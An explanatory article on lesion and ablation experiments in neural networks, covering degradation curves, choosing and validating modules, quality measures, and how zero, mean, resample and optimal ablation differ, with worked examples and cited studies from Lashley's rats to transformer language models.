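# Lesioning neural network modules: silencing growing fractions of units and reading the degradation curve

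## What a lesion experiment asks and where it comes from

In a lesion experiment, researchers switch off part of a trained neural network and measure how much worse the output gets. They do this to find out whether that part does the job they think it does. If they switch the part off in stages, first a tenth of it, then two tenths, and so on up to the whole, the graph of the scores at each stage is the degradation curve. The method comes from neuroscience, where experimenters were removing tissue from animal brains and retesting the animals decades before artificial neural networks existed.

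### Units, layers and modules

A neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps. A unit is one element of it whose output an experimenter can set separately, and the unit's activation is the output it gives on a particular input. In the simple networks that Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, uses to model brain damage, a unit multiplies each incoming activation by a connection weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a function g that squashes it into a fixed range:

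activation = g(bias + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …)

Here the x's are the activations of units in the previous layer, and the w's are the weights. A layer is a group of units that compute at the same step. Training gradually adjusts the weights and biases until the network's answers are close to the right ones. In image networks, the convenient unit is often a feature map, which is the whole grid of activations that one learned filter produces as it passes over the image.

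Language models use a design called the transformer, which handles text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe it as a set of parallel streams, one for each token. Each of these residual streams is a running sum. A layer reads the current total, computes something from it, and adds the result back. When a lesion silences a unit, the unit's term drops out of the sum, but whatever the earlier layers added remains, so the network still produces some kind of answer.

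A module is a named set of units that someone claims does a particular job. Engineers build some modules into a network, such as a separate block for memory. Researchers pick out others after training, such as the two hundred units that respond most strongly to plural nouns, which may be scattered over many layers. A lesion experiment tests the hypothesis that such a set is a working part of the network.

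### Silencing and the degradation curve

Silencing a unit, also called zero ablation, means setting its activation to zero on every input while the rest of the network runs unchanged. In the formula above, setting x₁ to zero removes the term w₁x₁ from the total of every unit that receives it. A lesion silences a chosen set of units in a trained network, with no retraining afterwards. By contrast, an "ablation study" in machine learning often means training a fresh network without the part, which shows whether a network could learn the task without it. Bullinaria also separates focal lesions, which remove particular groups of units or connections (as silencing a module does), from diffuse lesions, which add noise to all the weights or rescale them. Focal lesions suit models of stroke, and diffuse lesions suit models of diseases such as Alzheimer's.

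The lesion fraction, f, is the share of the module's units that have been silenced, and Q(f) is the quality of the output at that fraction. Suppose, for example, that a network has to judge whether a tone is high or low, and contains a module of ten units. Each unit gives +1 for a high tone and −1 for a low one, and is right on 70% of tones, independently of the others. The next layer adds the ten numbers and answers "high" if the total is positive, "low" if it is negative, and at random if it is zero. With all ten units working, the network is right about 90% of the time. Silencing a unit turns its number into 0, so the total depends on fewer units as f grows. With three units left, the answer is right when at least two of them are, which happens with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%. With none left, the total is always zero and the network guesses, so its score falls to 50%,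 which is the floor, the score of a network that has lost the ability.

Suppose a second network has the same accuracy, but in its module, unit 7 alone is right on 90% of tones and the other nine units output 0 for every tone. The experimenter silences the units in numerical order in both networks.

| Lesion fraction f | Accuracy, ten units contributing | Accuracy, only unit 7 contributing |
|---|---|---|
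| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 87% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 78% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

### Two questions for one curve

In the bottom row of both columns, silencing the whole module (f = 1) lowers the network's performance by 40 percentage points. This end point tests whether the module is necessary. A module is necessary for a stated task in a stated network when silencing all of it lowers performance by more than a stated tolerance. In symbols, Q(0) − Q(1) must exceed the tolerance, which might be 5 points here.

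A lesion can show that a module is necessary in the network tested, but not that the task itself requires it. Jarne and Laje (2019), in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, trained small recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, on tasks with signals that vary over time. Different networks solved the same task with different internal dynamics. A part that one network needs may therefore have no counterpart in another that performs just as well.

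The columns differ between 0 and 1, and researchers read this part of the curve as evidence of how the function is laid out over the units. The first network has a distributed encoding, in which many units each contribute a little and losing any one of them has only a small effect. The second has a localised encoding, in which the information rests on one identifiable unit and accuracy falls in a single step when that unit is silenced. An encoding that rests on a few identifiable units also counts as localised.

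The curve's end point is much safer to interpret than its course, which depends on the order of removal, because at f = 1 every unit is silent regardless of order. If the experimenter had silenced unit 7 first, the second network would have collapsed at f = 0.1. Averaging over many random orders would have turned this sudden drop into a gradual decline, so a gradual curve does not by itself prove distributed encoding.

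Distributed encoding also complicates the idea that each unit has a single function. Millière and Buckner point out that single units in real networks often help encode several unrelated concepts. Silencing one unit can therefore disturb other functions along with the one under study.

### Present, necessary, sufficient

Lesion experiments test whether a network uses the information in its activations, a question that the more common technique of probing leaves open. In probing, a researcher trains a small, separate classifier to predict a property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural, from the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to block letters thrown into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would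 conclude that the pond represents the word.

Mainstream philosophical theories set three conditions for saying that a pattern of activation represents something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, it must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and it must be able to misrepresent the thing. Probing bears only on the first condition. Evidence for the second requires an intervention, which means changing the pattern and observing the effect on the output. Silencing is the simplest intervention.

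Silencing still tests only necessity, not sufficiency. A module is sufficient when its activity is enough to produce the behaviour, given the rest of the network as it is. Suppose the tone network held an exact copy of its ten-unit module elsewhere, feeding the same sum. Silencing either copy would leave accuracy at 90%, so neither would be necessary, although each would be sufficient. A module can also be necessary without being sufficient. The units that bring the sound into the network are necessary for judging the tone, because the later units would have no input without them, but they do not compute the judgement.

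Activation patching is closer to a test of sufficiency because it inserts activity, whereas a lesion removes it. A researcher runs a language model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" with one component's activation replaced by the stored value. If the model now answers "Paris", that component's activity was enough, in that setting, to change the answer. Lesioning the same component might have almost no effect if other components supplied the same information.

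### From rat cortex to damaged networks

In 1902 the American psychologist Shepherd Ivory Franz published a study in which cats learned to escape from a puzzle box before he removed parts of their cortex. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, only frontal lesions abolished the escape response, and some of the cats with frontal lesions quickly relearned it. Franz later worked with Karl Lashley, who learned the surgery from him and ran a much larger programme on rats in mazes, systematically varying the size and location of the damage.

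Lashley drew two principles from the results. Mass action is the principle that the deficit grows with the amount of tissue removed. Equipotentiality is the apparent capacity of intact parts to take over the functions of damaged ones. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, Lashley (1930) reported experiments in which the loss of a learned habit was proportional to the extent of the injury and, within wide limits, independent of its location. He saw that this could mean either that the cells serving a habit were scattered widely and evenly over the cortex or that there were no specialised cells at all.

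A few years later Lashley and Wiley published what amounts to a degradation curve in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*. They trained 127 rats with cortical lesions and 60 intact ones, each on one of four mazes with 4, 8, 12 or 16 blind alleys, and then trained nearly all of them on a common maze with 8. On the common maze, excluding the first run, intact rats averaged 33 errors and rats that had lost less than 10% of the cortex averaged 53. For losses of 10–19%, 20–29%, 30–39% and 40–49%, the averages were 143, 293, 449 and 964, the last from rather few animals. Lashley and Wiley fitted the curve E = 38.39 × e^(0.0698L), where E is the number of errors and L the percentage of cortex destroyed, so errors doubled with roughly every ten percentage points of damage. They attached no importance to the exact formula, but they did care that the curve had no threshold. Earlier, smaller studies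 had suggested that lesions did little until they reached 15 or 20% of the cortex. With more animals the jump disappeared, and Lashley and Wiley attributed it to chance variation in inadequate samples.

The evidence that location was irrelevant was weaker. Among rats with about 16% of the cortex destroyed, mostly within one field, those with damage to the motor, bodily-sensation and visual fields made about 154, 173 and 156 errors, but those with damage to the auditory field made only 92. Not every function declined gradually with lesion size, either. When Lashley and Wiley collected 22 earlier measurements of the correlation between lesion size and performance, thirteen were above 0.50, six were below 0.10, and only three were in between. Some abilities seemed to depend on a particular area. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), by 1950 Lashley held that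 memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex, which allows for localisation at one scale and distribution at a finer one.

Lashley and Wiley's rats learned the mazes after surgery, so their error counts measure what a damaged brain can still learn, whereas lesioning a network without retraining measures what a trained network loses. The surgery was also less exact than silencing units. Large cortical lesions nearly always damaged structures underneath, though Lashley and Wiley checked and found that this damage did not account for the correlation between lesion size and errors. Later psychologists found other explanations for the gradual decline, according to W. W. Norton's account. One is that a rat in a maze relies on touch, smell, hearing and vision, so even strictly local connections would be spread over much of the cortex, and a larger lesion would destroy more of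 them. Another is that the brain might store each memory in several places.

The idea returned in the 1980s with connectionism, which modelled the mind using networks of simple units that store knowledge in the strengths of their connections. Early connectionists disabled units at random to study networks in general, and found that performance declined gradually as the damage grew, whereas an ordinary computer program tends to fail outright when a few instructions are deleted. They called the gradual decline graceful degradation and considered it a similarity to the brain. Millière and Buckner credit the finding to Sejnowski and Rosenberg in 1987 and Smolensky in 1988. Researchers use targeted lesions, which disable units with a suspected function, for the narrower purpose of finding out what a particular part does.

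Most lesion experiments on language models in 2025 and 2026 are targeted. Researchers silence neurons, learned features or attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that they suspect support a particular ability, then compare the damage to that ability with the damage to others. Some also compare a lesioned model's errors with those of people with aphasia, the loss of language that can follow a stroke.

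## Stating the claim and choosing the module, the units and the measure

Before silencing any units, the experimenter has to say which result would count against the claim about the module. Almost no result would contradict "This part of the network matters for grammar." In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make a claim of this kind testable in steps. The first version says that feature-selective neurons (those that respond mainly to one feature of the input, such as curves) are the "foundation" of how a network functions, which no experiment could refute. The second predicts that such neurons exist, which is testable but weak, since a neuron can exist without affecting the output. The third predicts that silencing them lowers test accuracy. The strongest version predicts that silencing curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on images of round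 objects, and more so the more selective the neurons are. It also includes an alternative hypothesis, that the network relies on directions (weighted combinations of many units), in which case silencing a direction should do more damage than silencing single neurons.

### The parts of a testable claim

A testable claim of necessity names the network, the task, the data, the quality measure, the tolerance and a comparison lesion. For Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, it might run as follows:

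*In Llama-3-8B, silencing these 400 neurons lowers accuracy at choosing between "is" and "are", on 1,000 sentences that played no part in choosing the neurons, by more than 5 percentage points, and by more than silencing 400 random neurons from the same layers does.*

The claim requires both that Q(0) − Q(1) exceed the tolerance and that Q(1) be lower than Q_c, the score after the comparison lesion.

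A lesion can satisfy one of the two inequalities and fail the other. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports lesions of neurons that respond to one sense of an ambiguous word, such as "match". The lesions replaced each neuron's activation with its average. In models of up to 345 million parameters, they changed the output three to five times as much as lesions of matched groups. But the changes were tiny, between 0.0001 and 0.001 in KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Changes that small would fall below most tolerances anyone would set in advance.

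The choice of measure can also decide whether units count as necessary. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bottle to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. The units were features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes activations as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. Munigety wrote down three possible outcomes beforehand: silencing the features that respond to particular names might ruin the prediction, weaken it or leave it alone. Silencing them weakened the prediction. Each silenced feature lowered the logit difference (the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one) by about 0.7, from an intact average of 3.73, but with fifteen features silenced at once the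 model still scored the right name higher on 98% of prompts. One feature would therefore count as necessary with a tolerance of 0.5 on the logit difference, while all fifteen together would not with a tolerance of 5 percentage points of accuracy.

Even a claim that passes applies only to the network tested, not to every network that could learn the task. The other units in that network adjusted their weights during training with the module in place. Retraining the network after silencing the module tests whether the remaining units can learn to take over, which is a different question.

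### Marking out the module

The simplest way to delimit a module is to use a component of the architecture, such as a layer, an attention head or a memory block. This requires no search, so the module cannot be an artifact of one. But engineers set the component's boundary, and it may not match any one function. For example, a layer of a language model contributes to many tasks.

A second way is to contrast the network's responses to two kinds of input. Researchers borrowed this method, the functional localiser, from brain imaging. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) gives a typical recipe. The experimenter runs the model on grammatical sentences and on matching ungrammatical ones, and records the absolute value of every unit's activation at the last token. For each unit, the Welch t-statistic then compares the two sets of values:

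t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the two sets and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sentences. The 1% of units with the highest t become the module. The cut-off is arbitrary, so the study repeats its main analyses at 0.5% and 5%.

Others cluster the weights, grouping units that have strong connections to one another, without using any task at all.

The last common way is to score each unit by its estimated effect on the output. Measuring the effect directly would take one lesion per unit, and Llama-3-8B has 458,752 neurons in its feed-forward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately). If L is the model's loss (its error on the right answer) and a is a neuron's activation, then silencing the neuron changes the loss by roughly −a × ∂L/∂a, and a single backward pass gives this derivative for every neuron. The estimate is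 inexact because the loss does not change linearly as the activation goes from a to zero. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, reduce the error by averaging the derivative at ten steps between the two values, a method called integrated gradients. Attribution patching uses the same linear approximation to estimate the effect of replacing the activation with its value on a contrasting input.

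The choice of unit also affects how drastic a lesion is. Silencing a neuron inside a feed-forward layer removes only that neuron's term from the residual stream. Some localiser studies use the coordinates of the residual stream at each layer's output as units. Setting one of these coordinates to zero erases everything earlier layers have added to it, so silencing 1% of them can be a much more drastic lesion than silencing 1% of feed-forward neurons.

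### Choosing on one set of data, testing on another

Whichever score the experimenter uses, some units will rank near the top by chance. Suppose a model has 10,000 units that do not distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and the experimenter compares their responses to 20 sentences of each kind. The top 1%, or 100 units, would have t-statistics above about 2.4, enough for each to pass an ordinary significance test. On 40 new sentences, the average t-statistic of those 100 units would be about zero.

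Real units show the same shrinkage. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for neurons selective for single concepts, such as Paris. They measured selectivity as d′, the number of standard deviations between a neuron's average responses to two kinds of input. In a representative model, the best neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the data used to find them and about 2 on new data. For several concepts, the d′ on new data was lower than that for made-up concepts.

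The remedy is to choose the units on one part of the data and run the lesion on another. With few stimuli, researchers can rotate the split. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) selected units on 90% of the stimuli, checked on the other 10% that those units still distinguished the two conditions, and repeated this ten times. This check confirms that the selection is stable, but not yet that the units matter.

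The broader the claim, the more the new data should differ from the data used in the search. Munigety tested the features from GPT-2 small on unfamiliar content words, names held out from the search and reworded prompts. The features' effects on the answer weakened substantially, even where they still responded to the right names. An attention head that the same study had identified by activation patching kept nearly all of its effect when the prompts were reworded. A claim about "names" in general needs a test set with names and phrasings that the search never used.

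### Are selective units the important ones?

The contrast method assumes that the units that respond most selectively are the ones the network depends on. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested this in image classifiers. For each unit, they took its average activation on its favourite class, μ_max, and on all other classes, μ_rest:

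selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8 for class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues silenced units one at a time and recorded how much the test loss rose. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to none. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so silencing the more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. They warned that selectivity for features simpler than classes, which they had not tested, might behave differently.

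Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance was the wrong measure. Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Silencing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss on one class out of 365 lowers the overall figure by 0.06 points, so it barely shows in the average. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, silencing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Selectivity predicted this largest single-class loss but remained a poor predictor of overall damage.

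The largest of 365 losses will be sizeable partly by chance, so these figures somewhat overstate the units' effects. But the damaged classes made sense, which chance would not produce. For example, silencing a waterfall unit hurt waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. The two results are compatible, and they show why damage should be measured on the inputs that the module is thought to handle.

Two years later, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested the other claim, that networks have to learn selective units. They added a term to the training loss that penalised the average selectivity of all units. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while losing roughly 2 points. In another, trained on a larger set of images, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2 points.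 So networks can classify images with very little class selectivity. Even so, a network that has learned to use a selective unit, such as the bed unit, can still need it.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, offered a reason why selectivity alone predicts the damage from silencing so poorly. They sorted the units of each layer into 16 equal groups by selectivity and average activation, then silenced one group at a time. Silencing the group that was both most selective and most active usually did far more damage than silencing its neighbours. This makes sense because silencing a unit removes only what it was contributing, which is little if the unit responds weakly, however selective it is.

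*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) applied localisers for social and mathematical reasoning to 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Silencing the most responsive 1% of units did no more damage than silencing random units or the least responsive ones. On one set of mathematics problems, silencing the least responsive units did more damage. Silencing units picked by the mathematical localiser also harmed social reasoning more than silencing units picked by the social localiser. The social contrast used only ten stories of each kind, and Jamaa and colleagues suspect that a broader set would pick out better units.

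Studies that choose units by their estimated effect on the output report much larger differences. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used attribution patching to find the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks, in six models. Disabling one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, such as language or physical reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks in different domains. Han and colleagues mostly replaced activations with values from a contrasting input, but silencing gave similar results. Testing on other tasks matters because an attribution score estimates damage to the task used to compute it, so damage to that task is partly built in.

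It also helps to choose units by comparing their estimated impact on the target task with their impact on random text. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports silencing 28 neurons, about 0.006% of the model. Silencing neurons with a much higher estimated impact on the target task than on random text reduced performance by 17.8%. Silencing neurons with a high average impact across inputs, or neurons picked at random, had almost no effect.

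These studies differ in several respects, so they cannot show that the score alone made the difference. Wu and colleagues changed only the score. They silenced neurons selective for Chinese or for English and measured the loss on new sentences in both languages. When they ranked neurons by activation times gradient, the Chinese lesion hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, while the English lesion selectively hurt English in only 5. They also ranked neurons by response strength in nine models, and each language then showed a selective deficit in seven of the nine. The apparent asymmetry between the languages therefore depended on how they chose the neurons.

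Strongly selective units can even matter less than others, or impair performance. Among Munigety's name features, selectivity and effect on the answer had a correlation of −0.56. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), silencing neurons selective for the agent of a sentence (whoever performs the action) lowered the score for identifying agents by 2.9% in the smallest model, but raised it by 14.4% in a larger one. Comparing responses takes little computation and is useful for finding candidates, but estimating their effect on the output better predicts which ones a lesion will show to be necessary.

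### Choosing the quality measure

Accuracy, the share of right answers, is easy to understand and has a known floor. But it depends only on which answer the model ranks first, so a lesion can remove most of the model's confidence before accuracy changes.

Log-probability registers the confidence directly. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer: 0 when the model is certain, and increasingly negative as the probability falls. Perplexity converts the average log-probability per token into a more intuitive number:

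perplexity = e^(−average log-probability)

A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Suppose a model has to choose between "is" and "are", and each of the four units in a module adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the right word. Nothing else in the model contributes to the difference. The probability of the right word is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the logit difference, and the model guesses when d is 0. The same is true for every test sentence.

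| Lesion fraction f | Logit difference | Probability of right word | Log-probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.73 | −0.31 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 50% |

Accuracy stays flat until the last unit is silenced and then collapses, which wrongly suggests that the module depended on that unit alone. The logit difference falls by the same amount with each unit, which matches what happened inside the module. Log-probability falls throughout, slowly at first and then faster. In a real test set, some sentences have a smaller margin than others, so accuracy would start to fall earlier, but an easy test can still fail to reveal a lot of the damage.

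The weakness of finer measures is that they can register changes nobody would care about. KL divergence between the intact and the lesioned model's outputs rises with any change, including an improvement. Saki Norouzi and colleagues used a measure with the same limitation. They silenced 5,228 neurons linked to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in Llama-3-8B, and counted how often the predicted next word changed its grammatical category. The category changed 41.2% of the time, against 3.6% when they silenced random neurons. The neurons clearly influence the choice of word category, but a sentence can often continue with either a noun or an adjective, so 41.2% is not a rate of grammatical errors. Reporting accuracy alongside a continuous measure guards against both problems.

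### Floors, ceilings and broken text

The flat stretch in the table is a ceiling effect. The task is so easy that the model can lose a lot and still score full marks. The opposite is a floor effect, where the model scores close to chance before any lesion. If it scores 28% on four-way questions, where guessing gives 25%, a lesion can lower its score by only about 3 points unless it makes the model worse than chance, so we can learn little about the module from a small drop.

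Floor effects are especially misleading on a control task, where the experimenter hopes to see no damage. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), replacing a language model's residual stream at one layer with its average lowered accuracy at reporting a hidden variable from 98% to 38%, while accuracy on a control task in the same format rose by 8 points. To check that the control score could fall, the researchers also silenced the feed-forward part of that layer. The control score dropped by 22 points, while scores on the tasks that needed the variable stayed the same.

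For language models, the floor depends on the scoring method. A lesion can leave a model repeating a phrase or producing incoherent text, and a test that reads the answer from that text then gives a score near zero, even if the model still encodes the answer. If the experimenter instead compares the probabilities of two fixed options, a model whose probabilities no longer favour either option scores about 50%. Jamaa and colleagues scored generated answers, whereas the earlier localiser study they followed up compared the model's scores for the options. This difference may account for part of the disagreement.

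Perplexity is a quick check for general breakdown if it is measured on ordinary human-written text rather than the model's own output, because a model stuck in a loop assigns high probability to each repetition. Reading the model's output helps to identify the kind of damage. Han and colleagues found that lesioning language neurons produced grammatical errors in the model's answers but largely preserved the reasoning, while lesioning physical-reasoning neurons produced wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. To measure such differences, judges (people or another model) can rate grammar and correctness separately, without knowing which texts came from the lesioned model.

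## Setting a unit to zero, and what other replacement values do

When an experimenter removes a unit from a network, the later layers still receive some number in its place, and the choice of number affects how much damage the lesion appears to do. Most researchers choose zero, which is a much better replacement for some units than for others.

### Following one zero through a transformer

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) describes a unit in a feed-forward layer using two lists of weights. The read weights w and a fixed function φ turn the incoming residual stream z into the activation, a = φ(w·z). The unit then adds a × c to the stream, where c is the list of write weights. Setting a to zero removes this term. In a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, c has 768 entries, and each of the twelve layers has 3,072 such units.

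Silencing the unit removes its contribution from the stream and, because of normalisation, also rescales what remains. Before a layer reads the stream, the network divides it by a measure of its overall size. Suppose, for simplicity, that the stream has only two entries and that this measure is its length. The other components have added up to (3, 0), and our unit, with activation 4 and write weights (0, 1), adds (0, 4). The stream is then (3, 4), which has length 5, so the next layer reads (0.6, 0.8). If we silence the unit, the stream is (3, 0), which has length 3, so the next layer reads (1, 0). The first entry has risen from 0.6 to 1, although the unit never wrote to it.

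A later unit with read weights (1, −0.5) received 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 before the lesion and receives 1 after it. Half of this increase comes from losing the second entry, 0.8, and the other half comes from rescaling the first entry from 0.6 to 1. This changes the later unit's activation and therefore what it writes, which affects the units that read from it, and so on up to the output.

In a real model, one neuron is one term among thousands, so silencing it usually rescales the stream very little. Silencing a module that supplies a large part of the stream can rescale it more. Even for important neurons, the rescaling may be a minor factor. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disturbed one or two such neurons in each of four language models and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the downstream response examined.

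### The mean and the deviation

An activation has a constant part and a part that depends on the input:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

A unit's activation on input x can be written as μ + δ(x), where μ is the unit's average over a reference set of inputs and δ(x) is the deviation from that average. Zeroing the unit removes both terms. Mean ablation sets the activation to μ, so it removes only the deviation.

Both methods delete all the information the unit carried about the input, since a unit fixed at any constant gives the same output for every input. They differ in how far they shift the rest of the network from its usual state.

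Suppose a unit's activation is 4.5 for plural nouns and 3.5 for singular ones, which are equally common, so its average is 4. The next unit multiplies this activation by 2, then adds a signal from elsewhere (+2 for past tense, −2 for present) and a bias of −8. It outputs the total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. During training, the bias settled at the value that cancels the first unit's average contribution of 2 × 4 = 8.

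| First unit's activation | Total, past tense | Total, present tense | Output, past tense | Output, present tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (plural) | 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3.5 (singular) | 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (mean ablation) | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 (zeroing) | −6 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Mean ablation removes the difference between singular and plural but preserves the one between past and present. Zeroing removes both, so an experimenter who used it would wrongly conclude that the first unit helps with tense, even though that unit carries no information about tense. Zero is eight standard deviations from this unit's average, and training did not prepare the next unit for it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component.

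García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) tested the same point in practice in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. Zeroing a transformer component's output is equivalent to deleting the component, while mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a constant bias. They used both methods to cut GPT-2 small down to a model that completes three-letter acronyms, removing each component whose replacement barely changed the output. With zeros, they could remove only about 20% of the parameters before accuracy collapsed. With means, they removed 33% and kept 100% accuracy, leaving only two attention heads and the feed-forward layers. Many heads that seemed necessary under zeroing therefore contributed little to this task beyond a constant.

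Sometimes the constant is part of what the experimenter wants to test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) give an example from a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its true workings are known. At each position in a string, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters to an attention head. These positions are the same for every input, so replacing the connection's signal with its value from another input changes nothing, but zeroing it destroys information the program needs. Whether the connection counts as necessary depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task.

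Mean ablation also requires a choice of reference set. If every noun in the set were plural, our unit's mean would be 4.5, and the "ablated" network would still receive the plural signal. The reference inputs should therefore vary in the property under study but otherwise resemble the test inputs. The set should also be large. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything outside a proposed circuit in GPT-2 with averages, the circuit's measured performance rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts.

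For open-ended tasks, a good reference set may not exist. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, studied attention heads in models that solve mathematics problems through long written reasoning, where prompts differ in length, content and stage of the argument. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mean ablation of five "reasoning" heads and of five heads from the original model's circuit both lowered the score on a competition test from about 60 to about 50. They switched to zeroing, which lowered the score on the same test from 66 to 59 and 53 for the two groups. But zeroing a third group, taken from a circuit for trivia questions, reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to exactly 0. This suggests that the model broke down generally, so the result is weak evidence of what those heads compute.

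### Borrowing an activation from another input

Resample ablation replaces a unit's activation with the value the unit had on a different input. The replacement is therefore always a value the unit actually produces, which zero may not be, but it carries information about the other input.

In the tone network, whose ten units are each right 70% of the time, replacing five units' activations with those from another tone does more damage than silencing them. If we silence five units, the other five together are right 84% of the time. If we instead give those five units their activations from a randomly chosen tone, half the time that tone is of the same kind, and the network is right about 90% of the time, as if it were intact. In the other half, five units point towards "high" and five towards "low" with equal reliability, so accuracy is 50%, and the overall average is 70%. Both methods remove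 the five units' information about the current tone, so the extra 14 points of damage come from misleading input.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the network process the input as if it were a different one or leave it with a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Zeroing can also spoof, as the tense example shows.

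A more careful version, counterfactual ablation, takes the replacement value from an input that differs from the original only in the property under study. For "The keys to the cabinet", that input would be "The key to the cabinet". Because the two inputs are nearly the same, the replacement causes fewer conflicts with the activations of other units. It also preserves what the unit encodes about the shared words, so it tests a narrower claim than complete removal does. The method needs matched pairs, which are easy to write for subject-verb agreement but hard for most real text.

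### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, fixes the unit at the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the intact model's output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the unit fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. No replacement method that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. If a method draws its replacements at random, its average loss is the average of the losses from the values it draws, which cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses. The best constant carries no more information about the input than the other replacements do, so any damage beyond its loss is spoofing.

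There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. They compare the methods on GPT-2 small, using two-name sentences like Munigety's and replacing one attention head or feed-forward block at a time.

| Method | Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
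| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing could have been avoided without giving the model any more information. Zeroing also ranked the components' importance least like counterfactual ablation did, so its errors go beyond exaggerating every component's importance uniformly.

If everything after the unit were linear and the loss were squared error, the optimal constant would be the mean. The two differ because later layers are nonlinear. For optimal ablation, the experimenter has to fit the constants on different inputs from those used to measure the damage, and refit them for every set of units in a sweep, since the best values for a hundred units together may differ from the best values for each alone. A constant fitted to one task can also supply something useful about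 that task, such as a general bias towards outputting names. Optimal ablation gives a lower bound on the damage from removing a module's information, so it is most useful for showing that even the mildest removal reduces performance.

### How much the choice changes the result

For small sets of important components, the choice of replacement value often matters less than Li and Janson's ratios suggest, and a strong effect usually persists when the method changes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports lesions of five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing the heads reduced performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6%, and mean ablation reduced it by 36.3%. For plain arithmetic, the reductions were 60.2% and 55.4%. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small ranked first for recalling facts under zeroing,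 mean ablation and swapping in values from a matched prompt.

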